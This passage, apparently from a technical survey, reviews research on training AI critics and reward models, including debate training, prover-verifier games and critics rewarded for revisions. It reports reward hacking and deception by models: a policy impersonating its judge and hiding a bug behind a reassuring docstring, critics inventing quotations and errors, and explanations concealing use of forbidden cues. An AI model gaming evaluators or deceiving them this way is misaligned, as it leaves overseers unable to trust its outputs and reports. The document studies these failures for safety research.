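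*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, from another team at Alibaba, reports a similar pattern. On a set of mathematics problems, the models very rarely reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. But on HelpSteer3 comparisons, 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those from a reward model with 7 billion parameters. "Flawed" means the critique did not sufficiently match the human one, so some may have made valid points that the human reviewer didn't mention.

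The researchers tested three ways of detecting flawed critiques on 49 hand-labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 36 cases when it judged the critiques directly, and in 39 to 46 when it compared all their points with those in human critiques, depending on how the researchers measured the overlap. When it compared only the core arguments, it was right in 44 or 45. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, was right in 24 cases when judging directly and in as many as 42 when comparing core arguments. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that an untrained language model is a poor meta-verifier for subjective comparisons, and that giving it human critiques to compare against helps a lot. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 had the advantages of expert training data and a subject in which objections are easier to settle.

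The training reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and $1+\lambda R_{process}$ for a right one. Here $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $R_{process}$ is 1 if the critique's core arguments are similar enough to those in the human critique and 0 otherwise. Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so the researchers also used examples that have them to train a model, MetaRM, to predict the reward.

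Adding the extra reward only to examples with human critiques worked worse than using the outcome reward alone on every example. MetaRM avoided this problem by supplying the extra reward where human critiques were missing. It had to be retrained continually on new critiques, because a fixed version became less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

The paper reports that with MetaRM, the 7-billion-parameter critic's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 0.6158 to 0.6481, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. However, the seven results listed for the full method average 0.634, which would make the gain about 1.9 points. The effect on a policy was clearer. Four judge models compared a policy trained with this critic to one trained with an outcome-only critic, and on average preferred the first in 52.3% of cases and the second in 39.4%. The first policy also wrote shorter answers, so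 length bias does not explain its advantage.

The critiques changed in much the same way as in Wang and colleagues' study. The outcome-only critic relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other critic used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often. The other critic also used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives, compared with the outcome-only critic's 1,633. This wider vocabulary suggests that it was responding more to each answer and relying less on a template, though it doesn't make the critiques true.

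### Right rejections of advanced proofs

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger models have the same problem. They collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts recorded the first fatal error in each proof, any smaller errors before it, and an explanation. Eleven models then judged the proofs and gave reasons.

The main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid proofs and accuracy on invalid ones. Kong and colleagues computed it from the verdicts alone, and again after another model, gpt-oss-120b, had compared the reasons with the experts' annotations. In a human evaluation, this model agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. Some of the results, in percent:

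| Model | Invalid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, with reasons | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 55.2 | 43.0 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.5 | 45.2 | 66.8 | 57.8 |

Checking the reasons lowered average balanced F1 by 9.0 points and accuracy on invalid proofs by 12.3. The reasons were deficient more often than the second drop suggests, because the scoring gives partial credit. A correct rejection scores 1 if its reasons fully match the experts', 0.75 if they find the main error but miss or add something smaller, and 0.5 if they match poorly. On average, correct rejections received about 79% of full credit, so between 43% and 86% of them must have lost credit for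 their reasons, depending on the mix of the two lower scores. Many may have lost it for small omissions rather than invented errors.

Accuracy on valid proofs barely changed, because a model that correctly accepts a proof gets full credit whatever it writes. As with DeepSeekMath-V2, the check applies only to complaints. Models that rejected more proofs were not always better at explaining why. Claude Opus 4.8 caught far fewer invalid proofs than GPT-5.5, but its correct rejections earned about 92% of full credit, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5. It may have rejected mainly proofs with obvious errors, which are easier to explain.

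GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The critic may have described these features accurately and still misled a reader about how much they mattered.

Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier in two ways and tested both versions on 94 held-out proofs. Rewarding only the verdict raised balanced F1 from 61.5 to 66.4. Making the reward also depend on the reasons raised it to 69.0, and accuracy on invalid proofs was 72.1% instead of 67.3%. These scores use only the verdicts, so they do not depend on the model that judged the reasons during training. However, with 94 proofs, the difference between the two verifiers is only a few cases.

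### When the reasons become the target

The designs differ in what they pay for a right verdict with bad reasons. This table assumes that the critic is grading a flawed answer and that the output is in the correct format:

| Reward | Standard for the reasons | Right verdict, sound reasons | Right verdict, no sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | None | 1 | 1 |
| Shao and colleagues | A meta-verifier's check of each defect | 1 | 0 |
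| Wang and colleagues | Experts' list of reasons | Up to 1 | 0 |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Experts' critiques, or MetaRM's prediction | 1 + λ | 1 |
| Kong and colleagues | Experts' annotations | 1 | 0.5 |

Under GRPO, these differences can disappear. If all four critiques in a group reach the right verdict, two with equally sound reasons and two without sound reasons, each of the last four rewards gives advantages of +1 and −1, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The outcome-only reward gives no signal. The choice of reward matters more when some verdicts are wrong. Suppose one critique is right with sound reasons, one is right with bad reasons, and two are wrong. The critique with bad reasons gets an advantage of −0.58 if its reward is 0, but +0.30 if it gets half the full reward, as in Kong and colleagues' scheme. Partial credit can therefore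 reinforce bad reasons while the critic is still learning to reach the right verdict.

Once developers reward a critic's reasons, the critic can also learn to exploit the measure they use. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* first used recall, the share of human reasons that the critic finds, and the critic responded by listing too many complaints. The researchers switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the critic's own reasons that match human ones. Late in long training runs, the critic began repeating the same criticism. Its reward for reasons rose to implausible levels, its critiques became very long and its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the grading model to check for repetition first.

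The average precision in Wang and colleagues' reward is open to a similar exploit, although they do not report seeing it. Average precision penalises unmatched reasons near the top of the list, but not ones that come after the last match. A critic with matches in first and third place would still score 0.42 if it added ten invented flaws at the end, and a person reading the whole list would have to check all ten. Wang and colleagues limit the length of the list when they test critics, but not when they train them.

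## Training against a critic, and training a critic to persuade

Developers often freeze a critic and use its scores to train a policy. The policy then moves towards whatever raises the scores, including things that don't appear in its critiques, so training can widen the gap between the critic's scores and its stated reasons. The frozen critic's explanations also get worse as flaws become rarer.

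### How selection raises the unstated part of a score

A critic's score for an answer is the sum of two parts:

$$S=E+U$$

The stated part $E$ is what a reader could work out from the critique, such as a deduction for a flaw it names. The unstated part $U$ is everything else that moves the score, such as a slight preference for long answers. Suppose that the two parts vary independently across the policy's answers and follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_U$. Among answers that score $d$ points above average, the unstated part is above its own average by

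$$\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_U^2}\,d$$

and the stated part accounts for the rest of $d$. Selecting high scores therefore raises both parts in proportion to their variances. With standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the variances are 1 and 0.25, so the unstated part supplies 20% of the gain. If developers keep the best of sixteen answers, the score rises by 1.97 points on average, and the critiques explain only 1.58 of them.

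Reinforcement learning that maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the drift penalty would ideally multiply each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{S/\beta}$. This raises the average stated part by $\sigma_E^2/\beta$ and the average unstated part by $\sigma_U^2/\beta$, again a split of 80% to 20%. The split changes if the two parts are correlated. The unstated part accounts for 29% of the gain at a correlation of 0.5 and none of it at −0.5.

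The split also changes during training. As the policy learns to avoid the flaws that the critic names, its answers differ less and less in their stated part:

| Standard deviation of the stated part | Standard deviation of the unstated part | Share of further gains that is unstated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

In the last row, no answer has a stated flaw, so any further gain must come from the unstated part. GRPO makes this worse because it rescales the scores in each group. Suppose the policy writes four path functions with a correct directory check, and the critic writes "No flaws found" under each. It scores them 9.2, 9.5, 9.5 and 9.8 because it rates longer answers slightly higher. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The longest function gets the same advantage as the function that scored 8 in the earlier group with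 two 3s, and the critiques don't explain why.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* similarly attributes both length bias and unfaithful reasoning to the tension between a proxy reward and the real quality of the reasoning.

### When only the listed flaws count

Developers could remove the unstated part by taking the final score out of the critic's hands. The critic would list flaws with a severity for each, and a short program would subtract the severities from 10. The critique would then account for every point deducted, though the policy could still mislead the critic about which flaws exist. If $F$ is the total severity of the real flaws, $M$ the severity of those the critic misses and $I$ the severity of those it invents, the score is

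$$S=10-(F-M+I)$$

A policy can raise this score by writing answers with fewer real flaws, but also by writing answers in which the critic misses more of them. For example, the faulty startswith check in the path function lowers the score by 7 points. The policy could repair the check, or it could move it into a helper function called "is_inside_safedir", with a docstring saying that the helper rejects every outside path. If the critic relies on the docstring and lists no flaws, the score rises from 3 to 10, just as it would after a repair. The critique would still be faithful, because the score depends only on the listed flaws, but it would be false because it omits the faulty check.

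In this example, the policy's answers have changed while the critic has stayed the same. If developers ran the critic again on last month's answers, it would write the same kinds of critiques with the same accuracy. Suppose it catches 90% of ordinary bugs but only 20% of bugs in code with a reassuring docstring. While 95% of the bugs are ordinary, it catches 86.5% overall. Once the policy has stopped making ordinary bugs, it catches 20% of those that remain.

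Outcome-only training, by contrast, changes the critic itself, so its critiques of old answers change too. Developers can tell a changed critic from shifted inputs by keeping a fixed set of old answers and having experts check the critic on both old and new ones. If its accuracy falls only on the new answers, the inputs have shifted.

This kind of shift can happen even when the policy's answers are improving. In the docstring example, the critic's detection rate collapsed because the policy had stopped making most of its mistakes. Developers also need to know that the answers are getting worse before they call the shift reward hacking.

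### A frozen judge in mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured both the judge and the answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The team trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one.

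In the baseline, the judge read each solution eight times, each time writing an evaluation and voting on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. They tracked the policy's accuracy and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance.

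The reward kept rising, while the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily. The policy's accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6% and then declined. This drop in accuracy while the reward was still rising shows that the policy was hacking its reward. The falling correlation is weaker evidence, because correlation can also fall for harmless reasons. For example, if a judge wrongly passes 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones, its correlation with the truth drops from 0.80 to 0.50 when the share of incorrect answers falls from 50% to 5%.

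In its solutions, the policy did so by using authoritative language, taking unjustified shortcuts and declaring some problems flawed. It also inserted comments that impersonated the judge, or an imaginary opponent called Bob who was mentioned in the prompts. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In one late example, a secretary receives letters 1 to 9 in order, each placed on top of a pile, and types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The correct answer is 704, which includes cases where letter 9 is already finished or arrives after some of the older letters have been typed. The policy counted only the orders in which letter 9 was still to come and was typed first, which gave 128. Its solution included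 the sentence "Bob can't find flaws" and repeated assurances that the argument was easy to follow. The judge retraced the same steps, called the reasoning sound and accepted 128.

The judge's evaluation also explains its verdict, and here a reader would see a clear, orderly explanation that repeats the policy's mistake. Over all of training, the judge's visible evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge's parameters never changed.

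Learning to exploit the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, a policy rewarded for correct answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for a policy rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. Even a few exploitable prompts could therefore do widespread damage.

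Two simple remedies made the problem worse. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. Requiring the policy to write its solutions in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the subsequent drop sharper.

### Adding a critic that gains from rejections

Kenton and colleagues' main remedy was debate, a training game in which a critic argues against each solution before the judge votes. Earlier training experiments had mostly assigned debaters a side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from such training, after a previous attempt found no significant gain. According to Kenton and colleagues, its debaters argued about multiple-choice questions and had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In Kenton and colleagues' DeepMind study,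 the solver can write any solution, and the critic responds to it.

One model plays both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. In either role, it can reason privately before it writes, and the judge sees only the solution and the critique. If a share $r$ of the judge's votes favours the solver, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. With six favourable votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

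With the critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed high for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. That compares with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for a policy trained on the true answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between them. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is too confident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The comparison pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, while training on true answers had only one run.

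The steadiness of the accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the checkpoints with peak accuracy. A developer without those answers would see only the judge's reward, which in the baseline kept rising after the policy had begun to get worse.

Some of that steadiness could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline with equally small updates would show how much this contributed. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the debate runs and did not collapse afterwards. Matches between earlier and later versions of the two roles also suggested that both had roughly stopped improving by then and were not cycling through the same strategies.

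One successful critique concerns a minimisation problem. The solver assumed that a cubic equation could have three positive roots at a boundary value. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the equation has only one real root there, so the claimed minimum is impossible. The judge rejected the solution. The critic's objection is correct, and a mathematically trained reader could check it quickly.

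### What the critic learned to write

The critic was rewarded for rejections, so although it often called solutions correct early in training, it rarely did by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also objected to ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

The default prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. Another prompt asked it for the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critic produced the same adversarial nitpicking with either prompt. A developer who read only the default prompt would have expected a much more honest critic.

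Without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate. Its critiques grew much longer, and the judge tended to side with the longer text. In their post about the study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs. The team therefore penalised critiques in proportion to how far they exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept the solver's training stable, although at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

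The limits also restricted what the critic could explain. The bug critique of the path function fits into 50 words. An objection to a long proof may need to quote a step, give a counterexample and show that the conclusion fails without that step. Cutting one of these could leave the judge unable to check the objection. Kenton and colleagues accept this drawback and consider judge hacking the likely default when developers train debaters without such restrictions.

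With a weaker judge, the critic became more openly dishonest. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as making up quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, training with the weak judge produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and no reply, even though the replies used capital letters and accusations. Letting the solver reply gave no such advantage with the standard judge.

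These false critiques still contributed to a useful training signal. In another test with the weak judge, the solver was prompted to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The solver soon learned to ignore its instruction and reached a peak accuracy similar to that of normal debate. Training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors.

According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, a critic that lies can still serve its purpose, because after training developers keep only the solver's first response and discard the critic's text. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. But they call the content of the critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work, because a critic that wins by being forceful may miss subtle flaws, and a restricted critic may be unable to explain them.

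### Being right and convincing the judge

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic argued badly because it lacked the ability to argue well. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers in its reward. They rewarded one version for classifying each solution correctly and another for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones.

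The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on validation problems, while the second improved only slowly. So the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but it had trouble writing critiques that changed the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial verdict. They did not analyse the critiques from this experiment. The two rewards also measure different things, so the critics' learning speeds are only roughly comparable.

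Another difficulty was that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. In that case, an accurate criticism of the step points to the wrong verdict. To decide properly, the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself, which is much harder than checking one step. Elasky and colleagues (2026), cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate without training helped only when the critic could classify answers better than the judge could.

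A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with a different result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve and judge most problems in the easier MATH dataset, which Kenton and colleagues believe is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, both roles still had much to learn about the math.

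A solver can improve while the judge's verdicts become less reliable. The earlier result about random noise suggests how. Suppose a spurious critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions are still more likely to be accepted, so training favours them. But if 80% of solutions are correct, about three quarters of all rejections are mistakes, and someone who reads the critiques to learn what is wrong with a solution would usually be misled.

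### Explanations that omit what the reward model dislikes

A preference for pleasing text can affect any model that explains itself. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied models that gave an answer with a step-by-step explanation. A reward model scored each answer and its explanation together, but had no information about the process that produced the answer.

Two tests each included a forbidden cue. In the first, the prompt contained a multiple-choice math problem and a "math book" that included its solution, with an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In the second, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. Removing the cue and asking again showed whether it had influenced the answer. An explanation counted as unfaithful if the answer matched the cue only when the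 cue was present and the explanation did not mention using it.

A reward model first picked the best of sixteen responses from Llama-3.1-8B, which raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 75.2% to 93.6%. The share of explanations that admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model tended to favour correct answers and penalise admissions, so a correct answer scored well if its explanation didn't mention the book.

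Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the response that the reward model prefers more likely relative to one it ranks low. They tested two reward models. They also tested a remedy in which a program adds a confession to the response before scoring if the answer matched the cue and changed when the cue was gone. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations for a single response and for the majority answer among sixteen:

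| Training | Mathematics, single | Mathematics, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B with confessions | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B with confessions | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |

Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, but does not always do so. The larger reward model raised the rate in every column, most clearly for pronouns. The smaller one raised it for mathematics and lowered it for pronouns. With added confessions, the rate was lower in all four columns for both reward models, though only slightly for mathematics.

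The program adds the confession whether or not the explanation has already admitted using the cue, so it mainly lets the reward model penalise use of the cue and does not directly reward honesty. An explanation can then become faithful because the model has stopped using the cue rather than started admitting to it. The method also depends on knowing which cue to remove, and Ferreira and colleagues tested only two prepared cases.

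They studied models that explained their own answers to questions, and did not test critics. A critic rewarded for convincing readers faces a similar incentive, because it may get more reward for citing a plausible bug than for admitting that it deducts points for short answers.

### Prover-verifier games and legible solutions

Training against a checker can also make text easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to write solutions that a much smaller model could verify, using grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted to know whether these solutions would also be clearer to people.

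In an initial experiment, a model trained only to reach correct answers became highly accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably.

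The alternative was a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which scores how likely they are to be correct. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round begins by training a new verifier, with known answers, on solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against it. The most effective reward was

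$$R=\begin{cases}c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $V'$ is the verifier's score minus the average for the batch. The value of $c$ is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and $h$ is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A correct solution that scores 0.6 above average earns the helpful prover 0.6. An incorrect one with the same score costs it 0.6. A correct solution that scores below average costs it 1, so the prover has to be convincing as well as right. Another reward that gave priority to correctness led to less stable progress.

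Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's and much more often correct. It remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might avoid some of it by letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable proof.

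The sneaky prover also became more persuasive. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw. The contractors caught the errors less often as training progressed, so text that fooled a small model also tended to fool people in a hurry. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Developers could use the sneaky prover's solutions to train better critics, but rewarding a prover for convincing errors also teaches it to make them harder to spot.

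When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, not for correctness, the verifier still became somewhat harder to fool. Human accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds, though this was another pilot study with design flaws. Readers therefore benefited only when the prover's reward used known answers to distinguish convincing solutions that were correct from those that were wrong. In all versions of the game, the verifier also learned from the errors that had fooled earlier verifiers, whereas the DeepMind judge stayed frozen.

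The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth. When the two had equal power, the verifier did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned every setting, so these limits may not be fundamental. Their evidence comes from one easy dataset with known answers.

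Later work has not established that such games reliably reward truthful argument. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in a related game between provers and an estimator. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasoned. Similarly, a critique can be checkable without being faithful. The same game might teach a critic to write objections that people can check in 45 seconds, if developers had reliable labels for real and invented flaws. But it would not reward the critic for reporting why it lowered a score.

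## Critics rewarded for the revisions they cause

Critics trained to convince a judge can succeed by bluffing. Developers can instead let the policy read the critique and try again, and reward the critic if the second attempt is better. Vague or false complaints should then earn little reward, because they give the policy nothing to fix. However, the reader is a language model, and a critique that helps a model revise may not help a person understand what was wrong.

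### From a first answer to a reward

For the path function, the loop has four steps:

1. The policy writes the function with the faulty startswith check.
2. The critic reads the request and the function, and writes a critique.
3. The policy reads the request, the function and the critique, and writes a second version.
4. A program tests both versions, for instance by calling them with "/safedir_other/x", and the results determine the critic's reward.

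The bug critique should lead to a repaired check and earn a reward. The style critique earns nothing because it leaves the security hole in place, though outcome-only training would reward both equally.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the reward on grade-school mathematics problems, keeping the policy fixed and training only the critic.

| First answer | Revision | Revision reward | Gain reward | Correction reward |
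|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

None of these rewards depends on whether the critic called the first answer right or wrong. Suppose 100 of 300 answers are wrong and the critic cannot tell which. Suppose also that when it urges the policy to change an answer, the policy corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 30% of the right ones. Urging changes to all 300 then corrects 30 answers and spoils 60. Compared with leaving every answer alone, this loses 30 points under the revision and gain rewards, so the critic learns not to urge changes. Under the correction reward, which subtracts only 0.2 for each spoiled answer, it gains 18 points, so the critic learns to urge changes everywhere.

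Xi and colleagues saw this pattern in training. With the revision and gain rewards, the policy spoiled fewer right answers but corrected few additional wrong ones. With the correction reward, it corrected more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer and worsened them on the other.

### A second reward for the verdict

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic is rewarded only for correctly judging whether a first answer is right. In the second, it receives the revision reward plus a weighted verdict reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for a critic and a policy with 3 billion parameters each. The earlier methods Retroformer and CTRL reward the critic only for revisions.

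| Critic | Right answers after revision | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Retroformer | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Since 63.1% of the first answers were wrong, a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 63.1% of the time. Retroformer's critic was barely more accurate than that, but its critiques raised the policy's accuracy by more than seven points. A developer who looked only at the revisions would have thought it was a decent critic.

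The revision reward can also undo what the critic learned in the first stage. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the critic's verdicts were right 68.2% of the time after the first stage. Accuracy fell to 61.6% when Xi and colleagues left the verdict reward and the drift penalty out of the second stage, but rose to 69.9% when they included both.

On harder problems, a critic can improve a model's answers even when most of its verdicts are wrong. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a different policy got 6.67% of its first answers right, and Critique-RL's critiques raised this to 8.50%. But only 30.1% of the critic's verdicts were right, while rejecting every answer would have scored 93%. The critic apparently approved most of the wrong answers, so a person who trusted its verdicts would have accepted them too.

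*RefCritic* (2025) rewards its critic for correct verdicts and effective revisions, and reports that the critic can locate the faulty step in a solution without being trained on labels for individual steps. *ReCrit* (2026) separates useful corrections from harmful changes in answers after feedback. Its 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.49% accuracy after feedback, compared with 38.15% before training.

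### A critic that changes with the policy

A policy's mistakes change as it learns, so advice that helped early in training may later be redundant. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train the critic and the policy together, on tasks that take many steps, such as finding a product on a simulated shopping site. Their method is called ECHO. The policy makes an attempt, which receives a score $s_o$ of up to 1. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques. The policy then starts the task again eight times, each time with one critique added to its instructions. If the new attempt scores $s_r$, the critic's reward is

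$$\ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta}$$

with $\eta$ set to 0.1. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05, which is meant to draw the critic's attention to small flaws in nearly perfect attempts. Standard GRPO undoes part of this by rescaling the rewards in each group, since all eight critiques in a group concern the same attempt. The logarithm still affects the spacing within a group. New scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give advantages of −1.11, −0.21 and +1.32, where a linear reward would give −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

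To test whether the critic needs to keep learning, Li and colleagues froze it and left everything else as it was. The scores below are for a policy with 4 billion parameters:

| Environment | GRPO without a critic | Frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
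| DeepSearch (research questions) | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

On two of the four tasks, using the frozen critic was worse than using no critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to stale feedback. But the frozen critic apparently never had any of ECHO's training, so the comparison can't show whether its feedback went stale or was poor from the start. Freezing a critic halfway through training would be a cleaner test. The training curves are better evidence of staleness, at least for WebShop, where the frozen critic looked strong early on and fell behind later.

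### Paying only for improvements that the critique caused

ECHO rewards the critic whenever the second attempt is better, even if the critique didn't cause the improvement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* proposes a reward called TAIScore that tries to credit the critic only for improvements its critique caused. The tasks are creative writing and research reports, which no program can verify. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether everything stayed true to the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which alone serves as the reward. This score isn't calculated from the four ratings, so a critique that the policy ignored could still score well if the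 judge considered the revision good.

The study also measured how much a policy improves when the critique contains no useful information. The same 8-billion-parameter model used different feedback to revise the same texts from WritingBench, a writing benchmark. The starting score was 72.33.

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
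| A TAIScore critic's critique of some other text | +0.55 |
| An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
| A critic trained to produce better revisions | +2.11 |
| A critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

Merely asking for another draft gives almost half the gain of the critic trained on revisions and about two thirds that of the large untrained critic. Mismatched critiques do poorly, which is good evidence that the TAIScore critic's advice is specific to each text.

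The advantage shrank after the policy trained on the revisions. The policy scored 75.96 with the TAIScore critic and 75.63 with the critic trained on revisions alone. Alternating between critic and policy training over three rounds raised the score to 76.72.

### Revisions as training examples

The policy can also learn from a critic that stays fixed during training. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-GRPO, in which the policy uses critiques to revise its answers whenever all its first answers to a question are wrong. Selected revisions join the first answers in one group, and numerical rewards determine each answer's advantage. The update makes successful revisions more likely in response to the question alone, without the critique.

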